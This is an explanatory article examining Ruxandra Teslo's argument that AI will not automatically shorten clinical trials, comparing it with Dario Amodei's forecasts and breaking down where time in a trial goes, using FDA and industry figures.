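# Will AI shorten clinical trials? Asimov Press's reply to Dario Amodei

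## What is the dispute about?

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a treatment in people. Before a company can sell a new drug, it normally has to spend years running several trials, one after another. In February 2026 the online biotechnology magazine Asimov Press published Ruxandra Teslo's essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for trial reform, was replying to an interview that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had just held with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects AI to make trials much faster. Teslo expects AI to produce better drugs, but she argues that better drugs do not by themselves make trials faster.

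### How a clinical trial works

A study counts as a clinical trial only if the researchers give people a drug and see what happens, instead of observing patients whom doctors are treating anyway. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, as published by the European Medicines Agency, researchers may run a trial to discover what a drug does, verify an effect they already suspect, find side effects, or track how the body absorbs the drug and gets rid of it.

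Before a trial starts, the researchers write a protocol, a plan that sets out who can take part, how many people the trial needs, how long it will last, what dose participants will get and what the researchers will measure. Usually there is a control group, which gets a placebo or the standard treatment. The researchers assign people to groups at random (randomisation), and often neither the patients nor the staff know who is getting the drug (blinding). Without these precautions, a difference between the groups might come from differences between the people in them, or from what patients and staff hoped would happen.

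A drug normally goes through three phases of trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, gives typical figures for each phase in *Step 3*, a guide for patients.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How the drug behaves in the body, what dose people tolerate, immediate side effects | About 70% |
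| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and how best to design Phase III | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a particular group of patients; rarer and slower side effects | 25–30% |

The three phases together last from about a year and a half to more than six years, not counting any gaps between them. Multiplying the percentages in the last column gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 percent. Teslo puts it at about ten percent, so by either estimate around nine in ten drugs fail. Her average success rate for Phase III is about 58 percent, roughly double the FDA's.

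A trial's endpoint is the outcome researchers measure to decide whether the drug works. A clinical endpoint records how a patient feels, functions or survives, for example whether she had a stroke, broke a bone or died. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as bone density, that researchers use because they expect it to predict the clinical endpoint. The choice affects how long a trial takes, because the trial cannot end before its outcomes have had time to occur. Teslo's extreme case is ageing, where a sponsor would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug lengthens life.

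Several parties have to act before a trial can produce results. The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts and manages the trial, arranges its funding, and often pays a contract research organisation to do part of the work. The trial takes place at sites, mostly hospitals and clinics, where an investigator, normally a doctor, is responsible for the participants. An ethics committee of medical and lay members reviews the protocol, the investigator and the material people read before consenting. This committee is called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) in the United States and a Human Research Ethics Committee (HREC) in Australia.

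Before testing a new drug in people in the United States, the sponsor must send the FDA an Investigational New Drug application (IND) with the animal data, manufacturing details and trial protocol. The agency has 30 days to review it. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, though the FDA describes holds as rare. After the trials, the sponsor applies for permission to sell the drug.

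### The people and the magazine

Patel interviewed Amodei on Friday 13 February, according to Fortune (2026). They discussed whether Anthropic should be buying far more computing capacity if it believes its own forecasts about AI, and briefly mentioned trials as something that might hold back the income from an AI that invents drugs. Teslo says Amodei forecast that trials will take one year, but in the transcript Patel published, the one-year figure is Patel's own supposition. Amodei also told Patel that he wanted the FDA's approval process to move faster, so he and Teslo both want reform. They disagree about how much AI can do without it.

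Teslo is a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy, a US organisation that funds science and technology projects, and a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, set up the project with Renaissance Philanthropy's support and held a policy workshop for it in October 2024. Teslo, then publishing as Ruxandra Tesloianu, wrote the project's opening statement, *The case for clinical trial abundance* (2024), with the physician Willy Chertman. They asked for a "supply-side" agenda like those campaigners had drawn up for housing and energy, with less paperwork and fewer people with a veto. The accompanying memos propose, among other things, shorter consent forms, lighter monitoring of trial data and better pay for participants. Chertman and Tesloianu also argued that if AI sped up laboratory research, trials would become an even tighter bottleneck,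 and they named Amodei as one of the people in AI who had noticed this.

Teslo has since continued to write about the same obstacles. Her profile at the Institute for Progress lists a paper from August 2025 on the FDA's unpublished records of failed drugs and two from January 2026, one on the twelve years it took to validate a single surrogate endpoint and one on ethics committees. Her essay for Asimov Press ends with a call for regulatory reform, which is also the aim of her project. This is a reason to check her figures but not to dismiss them, just as Amodei's position as head of a company that sells AI is not a reason to dismiss his forecast.

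Asimov Press is named after Asimov, a Boston biotechnology company that was funding it when Teslo's essay appeared. According to Asimov Press' *Ethics & Standards*, the company had no say in what the magazine published, and essays represented only their authors' opinions. The magazine paused in April 2026 and came back about six months later. It now describes itself as an editorially independent team within Renaissance Philanthropy, so Teslo and the magazine now belong to the same organization, which they did not in February.

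### Success rate and duration

Teslo mainly argues that the interview confuses a trial's success rate with its duration. The success rate is the probability that the drug turns out to be effective and safe, which depends on how good the drug is. The duration depends mostly on how long it takes to recruit patients (say, 1,000 across ten sites), work out what the regulator wants, ship vials that must stay cold to hospitals in several states, and wait for bodies to metabolise the drug and for side effects to appear. Better drug design raises the success rate but changes the duration little, because these tasks take about as long for a good drug as for a bad one. Teslo compares the situation to London, which has a housing crisis although builders have known for centuries how to put up a house. She blames planning, the use of environmental rules to block building, and neighbours who object. These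 obstacles would remain even if AI helped architects draw more efficient floor plans.

The comparison fits some of the delays on Teslo's list better than others. A legislature could change the requirements for a trial application, just as it could change planning rules, but deregulation would not shorten the months a side effect takes to develop. Teslo has both kinds of delay in mind, and they need different remedies. She also defines duration as the time a trial takes once it has started, but some of the delays she complains of, such as getting permission from the regulator, come before the first patient takes part. Her argument is consistent only if duration includes the preparation.

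Teslo anticipates the reply that if AI became so good at designing drugs that nearly all of them worked, trials might become a formality, perhaps slow and expensive but no longer much of an obstacle. She answers that trials do two jobs. Large Phase III trials mainly confirm that a drug works and is safe. Researchers use small early trials mainly to learn how the drug behaves in a human body and how the disease responds. She argues that near-certainty about new drugs would require AI systems trained on plenty of human data, which have to come from these early trials. Today's systems learn mostly from cells in dishes and from animals. Even a drug that everyone expects to work must show a benefit on some endpoint, which in a chronic disease can take years.

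Teslo concedes a good deal. She is optimistic that AI will design better drug candidates, and she accepts that AI tools already help to draft regulatory submissions, choose sites, match patients to trials and handle data, though she places all of this "at the margins". She also accepts that AI could help to find new surrogate endpoints by picking out promising biological markers and comparing data across trials. In a footnote she grants that a sponsor can sometimes stop a trial early because the drug is doing overwhelmingly well, and that such a drug may qualify for faster handling at the FDA, but she does not regard this as a general solution. She argues that technology alone cannot remove these bottlenecks. The published title, which includes the word "automatically", fits that argument better than the blunter title in the citation line under the essay, "AI Will Not Solve Clinical Trials".

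### An earlier reply, and the essay's reception

Asimov Press had answered Amodei once before. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Niko McCarty, the magazine's founding editor, replied that November in *Levers for Biological Progress*. He liked the vision but doubted that a shortage of intelligence was what limited progress. Inserting DNA into cells can take a week of laboratory work, and human cells divide only about once a day. Biologists also can't predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to test it. McCarty therefore wanted faster experiments and better measuring tools, which would also supply the data to train better AI.

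Teslo's argument is much like McCarty's, but it concerns the hospital rather than the laboratory. McCarty deliberately left out clinical trials and hoped someone else would cover them. The two disagree, though, about the cost of trials. McCarty writes in a footnote that if future AI can identify useful drugs, the main costs of trials, such as recruiting patients, "will be well worth spending the money on". Teslo thinks those costs already keep companies from testing promising drugs, and her main example is osteoporosis.

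The same month, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which reprinted three passages from Teslo's essay without comment. In March, Asimov Press' *That's All, for Now* announced the magazine's pause and listed the essay among those that had been "widely discussed in policy circles", though this is the publisher's own estimate. The idea that trials are the real bottleneck had already appeared a week before the interview in Perrigo (2026), *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*, a TIME article about Formation Bio, a startup that uses AI to speed trials up. The startup's business depends on the kind of help that Teslo considers marginal.

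### What Teslo's conclusion depends on

Teslo's conclusion depends on several claims, any one of which could be false on its own. Most of the time in a trial must go to recruitment, administration and waiting for outcomes, and a more effective drug must not shorten that time by much. Long trials must deter enough investment that good candidates go untested. Surrogate endpoints could shorten the wait, but Teslo argues that the obstacles to using them are more institutional than scientific. AI must be unable to predict a drug's effects in people without much more trial data. The savings from using AI tools to run trials must be small, and the savings from new rules, such as a version of Australia's lighter scheme for early trials, must be large.

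Some of these claims are about AI as it is, and others are about AI as it might become. Amodei's forecast is about what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work through computers and can direct experiments. Measuring how many weeks today's software saves in recruiting patients would help test Teslo's claim about the margins, but it would be much less useful for judging Amodei's forecast. Waiting for fractures to happen is a problem for any AI, however capable, as long as regulators insist on counting them.

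## What has Amodei said about the length of trials?

Teslo opens her essay by quoting Amodei from an interview with Patel. By her account, Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, and Amodei replied that progress in AI drug design would speed trials up: "clinical trials will be much faster … let's say, they will take one year". The rest of her essay argues against that forecast. The interview transcript differs from her account, and Amodei has made the case at greater length in two essays, one before the interview and one after it.

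### The quotation and the recording

In the transcript Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel does make the remark about failed trials. Amodei answers that he makes "exactly that point" in "Machines of Loving Grace", where he says trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then says "suppose it takes a year for the clinical trials to work out". Amodei neither accepts nor disputes the figure, and when Patel has finished, he asks whether a company would gain much more from buying $1 trillion of computing power a year than from buying $300 billion.

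A machine transcript of Patel's recording, made with Cockatoo, keeps the repetitions and false starts that editors often remove before publication. At about 54 minutes, it has "not instant, not infinitely fast" followed by "suppose it takes a year", which is almost the same as the published transcript. The phrase "let's say, they will take one year" is in neither version. Teslo's quotation seems to join Amodei's "much faster" to Patel's supposition, and it drops "not infinitely fast".

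A reader of the machine transcript could easily mistake the whole passage for Amodei's, because the transcript has no speaker names and runs the two men's sentences together in one paragraph. Teslo may have worked from a text like that, but this is a guess. The content of the passage does support Patel's speaker labels, because the sentences after the supposition continue an argument that Patel was making against Amodei.

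That case was about data centres. Amodei guesses that within one to three years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for powerful AI running in millions of copies. Patel asked why Anthropic, if it believed this, was not buying all the computing power it could. Amodei replied that he was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them based on a guess about future sales. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from the end of 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

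Amodei used medicine as his example of the lag. Even if an AI could invent a cure for everything, people would still have to manufacture the drugs, take them through the regulatory process and get them to patients. Doctors have had a polio vaccine for fifty years, he said, and health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the remotest parts of Africa. Patel replied that if existing companies did not want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own company, and if trials held up its drugs for a year, they could spend the time on AI research. Patel assumed the one-year delay for the sake of argument, while Amodei argued that medicine would be slow to bring in money.

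The exchange still lends some support to Teslo's complaint that the interview confuses the success rate of trials with their duration. Patel talks about trials that fail. Amodei says he has made exactly that point, then talks about trials that go fast. Neither explains how one leads to the other, though Amodei had done so sixteen months earlier.

### The argument in "Machines of Loving Grace"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei rejected both the view that very intelligent AI would transform the world within days and the opposite view that slow experiments and institutions would leave it little to add. He borrowed a way of thinking from economics, in which an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He wanted to ask, in the same way, how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

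Amodei lists five things that could limit how much AI speeds up progress: the fixed speed of the outside world, including cells and animals; missing data; systems too chaotic to predict; human rules and habits, including the legal requirements on clinical trials; and the laws of physics. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But he expects some of these limits to weaken over time. AI might help to improve the trial system, help to create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials become cheaper or less necessary.

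Amodei says that a lot of the slowness of trials, "though by no means all", comes from the need to test "drugs that barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, he writes, lengthens life by a few months and has serious side effects. Such a small effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between patients, so researchers need a huge trial to have a good chance of detecting it (the trial's statistical power). They also have to measure the side effects carefully, because a small benefit may not outweigh them. A drug that works very well needs less testing, and regulators have faster routes for approving it. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks it should arguably have taken them about two.

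Better drugs therefore lead to faster trials through a larger effect size, meaning how much better patients do on the drug than on the comparison treatment. Effect size is different from the success rate. If a drug is almost certain to work but helps each patient only a little, its trial will probably succeed but will still have to be very large. Teslo mostly discusses how confident a sponsor can be that a drug will work. She deals with very large effects only in her footnote about trials that stop early, so her main distinction does not answer Amodei's argument as written.

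Amodei also gives the one-year figure in this essay, where he describes the delays he expects as "~1 year end-to-end for a drug". So although Teslo attributed words to him that he had not said in that exchange, he had already published the number. His published claim is more cautious than her quotation because it concerns drugs that work really well, but it is also bolder because "end-to-end" covers the whole process and not a single trial. By the FDA's typical figures, the three phases alone take at least a year and a half.

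Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten depends heavily on that one-year figure. He wants companies to test a great many drugs at once, but he also allows for "a few tries", in which researchers use the results from one drug to design a better one. A decade has room for several such rounds at a year per drug, but only one at the seven or eight years that Amodei gave in 2026 as the usual time. Testing a thousand drugs in parallel would not help, because the second generation would still have to wait for the results of the first. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of rounds. He thinks this will matter most for ageing, where outcomes take decades, and he suggests that a reliable biological marker may be the most important need there.

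Amodei also blamed bureaucracy for the length of trials, though less than he blamed weak drugs. He wrote in 2024 that trials involve many regulatory requirements that he and many others believed added unnecessary time. He also thought agencies were not very good at weighing a small benefit against side effects, partly because of bureaucracy and competing interests.

### What he wants from regulators

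By 2026 he was giving regulation more weight. Later in the interview, Patel asked whether a patchwork of state laws would keep people from the benefits of AI. Amodei replied that he worried more about drug approval than about chatbot laws. He said AI would discover drugs so much faster that "the pipeline will get jammed up". He expected many of the new drugs to be plainly safe and effective, and said they might not need all the "superstructure" that regulators had built for "an era of drugs that barely work".

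A jam can delay drugs even when their own trials are short. In 2024 Amodei relied on companies being able to test many drugs at once, but if regulators can handle only so many applications, the extra drugs have to wait. A shortage of hospitals or patients would have the same effect, though he did not mention either. Without more capacity, faster discovery could make the one-year figure harder to reach.

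Amodei was not very alarmed, at least about rich countries. He told Patel that regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and likely to be very profitable. He was "a little worried" that new medicines would arrive too slowly, and more worried that people in poor countries would not get them at all. Teslo's example of osteoporosis suggests a limit to his argument about regulators, because commercial pressure cannot get a drug approved if no company has paid to test it.

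In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published four months after the interview, Amodei asked for tighter rules on AI itself, a proposal that Axios put in the headline of *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But he feared that rules for the products of AI, such as medicines, would be too strict. He expected AI to produce many more drug candidates for regulators to review, with larger effects and fewer safety problems, including some for diseases that nobody has yet treated successfully and some that would be entirely new kinds of therapy.

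Amodei wrote that some of this would speed things up without any reform, because larger effects "can lead to smaller, less expensive clinical trials" and can qualify a drug for accelerated approval. But he said drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that drugs often don't work and often aren't safe. He concluded that without reform, AI would "simply jam or overload" the system. He did not repeat the one-year figure in this discussion or give another.

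Amodei asked agencies such as the FDA to begin setting standards for evidence that comes from AI simulation or analysis. He named six possible uses:

- modelling how the body processes a drug and how the drug acts on the body
- predicting toxicity, so that companies need not test a drug on several animal species
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials need not cover such a wide range
- confirming from large datasets that a biological marker is reliable
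- creating synthetic control arms, comparison groups that researchers build from data instead of recruiting more participants
- developing surrogate endpoints, particularly for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells

Amodei wanted agencies to decide in advance what proof they would need to accept these methods, so that companies could stop running unnecessary tests once a method had been shown to work. He was not asking the FDA to accept all of them at once. He also asked for "more radical and flexible" kinds of accelerated approval, while saying that reform must not let through "snake-oil drugs".

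These requests would affect different parts of the process. Toxicity prediction would mostly reduce animal testing before a drug reaches people. Better dosing and synthetic control arms would make trials smaller, which should shorten recruitment. In trials for chronic diseases, though, the long wait is for patients to have fractures, lose their memory or die. Of the six uses, surrogate endpoints would shorten this wait most directly, and the work on biological markers would be a step towards them.

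### The promise to investors

In the second half of 2026, Amodei's forecasts became part of Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. In August, Constantin's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026) reported that he had conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not delivered. Later that month, Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) quoted a post in which he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" in biology and medicine, and for "early glimmers in the coming months".

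In a video for prospective investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, compared this with a more carefully worded letter to investors from Anthropic's seven founders. They wrote that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" these and other diseases.

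Amodei was more careful in 2024. He thought then that cancer deaths and new cases might both fall by 95 percent or more, but that some rare and difficult cancers could well persist. He expected medicine to prevent Alzheimer's, but thought that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He also counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. In February 2026 he told Patel he was about 90 percent sure that it would arrive within ten years, and according to the machine transcript he called one to three years "more like a 50-50 thing". If it arrived at the end of those three years, in early 2029, his own range for the medical progress would run from 2034 to 2039. To meet the promise of less than a decade, which expires in late 2036, either powerful AI must arrive early or the medical progress that follows must be fast.

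Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. MIT Technology Review objected that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip, according to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

At the present pace, seven years of trials could fit within the ten years of Amodei's forecast, but only if the necessary drugs entered trials by about 2029. Nearly all of them would have to succeed at the first attempt, since there would be no time for a second, and then reach patients almost at once. That is very hard to believe for four groups of diseases, and Amodei himself has called one of them, cancer, extremely varied. His forecast therefore depends on trials becoming much shorter, which Teslo disputes.

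### Anthropic's drug business

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these forecasts because it sells its AI model, Claude, to drug companies and has begun to develop drugs of its own. A day after Anthropic's shares began trading, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* described curing diseases as the company's plan for showing investors that it could keep growing. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reported that the company wanted to make life sciences research and development ten times faster, and that it had opened its own laboratories and bought a startup, Coefficient Bio.

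In the summer Anthropic announced Claude Science, a tool for researchers, and plans to study overlooked diseases, WTOP News reported in *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Anthropic would concentrate on the early work before human trials and on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use Claude Science, Jensen (2026) reported in *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*. By October Anthropic had research partnerships with six organisations and its own programmes on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026).

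The muscular dystrophy work came with the purchase of Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company whose only employee was its founder. Long Yue (龙玥) reported in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the founder had used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. He took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months, with encouraging early results. If all goes well, the company expects to be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Trials usually take seven to eight years, so a treatment that entered them then would finish at about the time Amodei's decade ends.

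Some of Anthropic's business involves running trials. ICON, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, is giving Claude to 40,200 staff. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules*, reported Anthropic's statement that enrolment, not science, delays up to 80 percent of trials. Teslo could have cited that figure herself. Enrolment can be slow because a trial needs many patients or because hospitals and sponsors are bad at finding them. A stronger drug might reduce the number of patients needed, but it would not help hospitals and sponsors find them.

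Anthropic's founders also told investors that its work could cut the writing of trial reports "from months to minutes". On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei described what seems to be the same kind of task in more detail. He said Claude took five minutes to write a report that normally takes about nine weeks, and a person then spent a few days checking it. That would save roughly eight weeks, after the patients have finished the trial.

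### Where Amodei and Teslo differ

Amodei and Teslo agree on more than her essay suggests. Both think regulation makes trials longer than they need to be. They also both want surrogate endpoints, and use ageing as their example of a condition for which waiting for the final outcome takes too long. In 2024 Amodei imagined new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials, while Teslo has an existing one in mind, Australia. She expects that people will have to win such reforms through politics, however good the technology becomes, whereas he expects AI to help find ways around the obstacles over time. In June, though, he too was asking regulators to act first.

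Teslo and Amodei disagree mainly about how much a better drug shortens its own trial. Teslo writes that a trial's length is "largely independent of how confident we are in the drug itself". Amodei writes that a lot of the slowness comes from drugs that barely work. Both could be right, because she means confidence in the drug and he means the size of its effect. But she concludes that timelines will not shrink until someone removes the operational and regulatory bottlenecks, while he concludes that they will shrink somewhat anyway.

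Neither Amodei nor Teslo gives a figure. Amodei's "a lot" could mean a third of the time or nine-tenths of it, and Teslo's "largely" is just as vague. A larger effect can reduce the number of patients a sponsor has to recruit, and sometimes how long it has to follow them, but it doesn't shorten the months spent writing contracts, getting approvals and preparing hospitals. The strength of Amodei's argument depends on how much of a trial's time goes to each of these tasks.

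## Where does the time in a clinical trial go?

A drug that reaches the market has usually spent eight to ten years in trials and regulatory review. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, examined FDA files on 405 drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first study in people to approval was 8.3 years, but a few took less than three years and others more than twenty. Smith, Hart and colleagues, in *Accelerating Drug Development*, found about the same median for drugs first approved anywhere in the world between 2020 and 2024, excluding those for COVID-19.

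Smith and colleagues work for IQVIA, which runs trials for drugmakers and publishes a yearly figure for how long drug programmes take. Each programme covers one drug for one disease. The figure was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). A year earlier, *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years. If IQVIA's revisions alone can move the figure by almost five months, a small effect of AI would be very hard to spot in it.

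### One drug's path to approval

The durations of the steps come from different studies, which use different samples and mix means with medians, so they don't add up exactly to these totals.

The sponsor first writes a protocol. For a late-stage trial, this takes several months and sometimes half a year, with about seven internal review meetings, according to *Insights Informing Strategies for Optimizing the Collection of Clinical Trial Data*. Between 2018 and 2021, sponsors made at least one substantial change to 82 percent of Phase III protocols, and the average was 3.5 changes. These figures come from slides by Ken Getz, who directs the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, in the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025). Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* estimates that changing who may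 take part can delay a trial by three to six months, because ethics committees have to approve the new version and every site needs new consent forms and training.

Before the first trial in people, the FDA has 30 days to review the investigational new drug application (IND), and an ethics committee has to approve the protocol. In Britain in October 2025, 62 percent of commercial drug trials recruited their first participant within 150 days of applying for regulatory approval, against a target of 95 percent, according to *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* (2026).

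Sponsors also have to agree on a contract and a budget with each hospital. In Getz's figures for 2021 to 2024, the time from the final protocol to the first patient's first visit averaged 204 days in Phase II and 208 in Phase III, up from 142 and 163 days ten years earlier. CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (2018) reported that companies told the Tufts centre that starting up a new site took 28 percent longer than starting up one they had used before.

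A trial can enrol its first patient long before most of its hospitals are ready. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* describes a survey of eight drug companies about their main cancer trials from 2020 to 2025. In the United States, the companies opened their first site a median of 124 days after finalising the protocol, but needed another 309 days to open three-quarters of their planned sites. In other countries, they took 308 days to open the first site and another 34 to 126 days to reach three-quarters. The companies blamed the American delay on slow budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and a shortage of staff and resources at the sites.

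Recruitment took a median of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to O'Dwyer. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) attributes part of the increase to cancer trials, which are slow to fill and made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting, although they recruited faster than before. Phase III trials have also grown. They averaged 737 patients at 106 sites in 2025, compared with 597 patients at 65 sites in 2015, according to Getz. The average site therefore goes through the contracts, reviews and training for about seven patients, down from about nine.

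Treatment and follow-up overlap with recruitment, because doctors treat the first patients while still recruiting the last ones. Getz measures all three together, from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's last visit. This period averaged 882 days in Phase II and 1,113 days, or about 37 months, in Phase III. If recruitment takes 16 of those months, about 20 remain after the last patient joins. This estimate is rough because IQVIA's recruitment figure is not specific to Phase III.

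After the last visit, staff spend about two months checking the data and correcting errors before they lock the database. Statisticians can then analyse the results. The nine weeks Amodei gave for writing a report would be in addition to this.

Getz's slide labels all these durations as business days, but they are probably calendar days. If they were business days, an average Phase II trial and an average Phase III trial would together last nearly ten years, longer than the median drug's entire path to approval. In calendar days, an average Phase III trial lasts about three years and nine months. The shares of time are the same either way.

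Part of a drug's development time passes between trials. Roland put these gaps at a total of 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and the IQVIA Institute reported that they grew by three months in 2025. O'Dwyer blames late decisions about which drugs to continue, and staff and resources that aren't ready once a decision is made. Companies have some control over these gaps. According to Smith and colleagues, the drugmaker Eli Lilly cut its average development time from about 10.5 years to between 8 and 8.5, partly by shortening the transitions between stages. This sometimes saved more than eight months per programme.

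Finally, the FDA reviews the finished application. The median review time for new drugs it approved in 2024 was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. Of the 46 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025, 39 (85 percent) were approved in the first round of review, according to its report *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). That figure overstates the odds of first-round approval because it leaves out drugs that the agency has still not approved. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, which counts applications rather than approved drugs, gives first-round approval rates of 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones. Brown and colleagues found that drugs that needed more than one round spent 829 more days in review.

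### Biology, operations and rules

A trial's length depends partly on biology, which determines how long the outcome takes to appear. It also depends on rules and on operations, such as finding sites and patients and delivering supplies. Every trial goes through the same steps, from start-up to data cleaning.

| Step | Recent duration | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the protocol | Several months, up to half a year | Operations |
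| FDA review of the IND | 30 days | Rules |
| Start-up, from final protocol to first patient | About 7 months | Operations and rules |
| Recruitment | About 16 months | Operations |
| Treatment and follow-up after the last patient joins | Roughly 20 months in Phase III | Biology |
| Data cleaning | About 2 months | Operations |
| Gaps between trials | About 17 months per programme | Operations |
| FDA review of the finished application | About 12 months | Rules |

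On these figures, start-up takes about 15 percent of a Phase III trial's time, recruitment 36 percent, treatment and follow-up after recruitment ends 45 percent, and data cleaning 4 percent. This supports Teslo's claim that much of a trial's length comes from running it. But waiting for patients' outcomes takes the longest, and her proposed reforms of paperwork and approvals would not shorten it.

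The data do not allow us to divide a trial's time cleanly among its causes. American hospitals negotiate budgets while their committees review the protocol, and the Friends of Cancer Research survey has no separate figures for the two. Recruitment is slow partly because hospitals are short of staff, partly because some diseases are rare, and partly because of the protocol's demands. The average Phase III protocol now has 35 eligibility conditions, and about three in ten people screened never enter the trial. Some of those conditions protect patients, some make the result easier to interpret, and some may be unnecessary.

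Treatment time is the hardest to classify. Biology determines how fast bones break or tumours grow, but regulators decide which endpoints they accept, so not all of the 20 months are fixed by nature.

### Differences between diseases

Smith and colleagues compared three disease areas, counting the years from the start of Phase I to a drug's first approval.

| Disease area | Fastest tenth, at most | Fastest quarter, at most | Median | Slowest quarter, at least |
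|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, without COVID-19 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Cancer | 4.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| Immune disorders | 6.2 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10.2 |

They think drugs for infections are faster because the outcomes are clear and the need is often urgent, while chronic immune disorders can require longer observation. Brown and colleagues also found that antiviral drugs took less time than other classes. But the medians differ by only 1.6 years, whereas a slow cancer drug takes at least six years longer than a fast one, so disease area alone explains little of why one drug takes twice as long as another.

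Experience may explain some of it. Vertex took 1,043 days to get elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, from its IND to approval as part of a combination. Its earlier drugs for the same disease had each taken more than 2,000 days. Brown and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the company's experience and its greater certainty about what regulators wanted.

Teslo uses cancer as her example of a field where trials finish relatively quickly, but in the figures that CTTI published, cancer trials are the slowest. An average Phase II or III cancer trial takes 1,599 days from final protocol to locked database, compared with 1,081 days for other diseases. Yet cancer drugs reach patients sooner. AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) summarises a study by Hediger and colleagues of 519 drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2024. The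 median time from the first trial to insurance coverage was 7.9 years for cancer drugs and 9.3 years for all drugs.

Hediger and colleagues think this is partly because the FDA has long approved cancer drugs based on a single main trial. Many cancer drugs also receive accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint and confirm the benefit later. Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval was associated with about three fewer years of development. Teslo is right that cancer drugs have a faster route to market, but the individual trials are not shorter.

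Seven of the eight unusually fast drugs in a table by Smith and colleagues treat rare diseases, for which regulators may accept one small trial. But Brown and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, drugs with the FDA's rare-disease status took 1.5 years longer than other drugs, possibly because companies struggled to find patients and had to develop new endpoints.

### How often drugs succeed, and what failures cost

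Getz puts success rates for 2014 to 2021 at 63 percent for Phase I, 31 percent for Phase II and 58 percent for Phase III. The Phase III figure matches Teslo's, which suggests that the 25 to 30 percent in the FDA's guide for patients is too low. Multiplying the three rates gives an 11 percent chance that a drug entering trials reaches an application for approval. Getz estimates the chance of getting from IND to approval at 8 percent, down from 19 percent in the 1990s. His estimates range from about 5 to 19 percent depending on the disease area.

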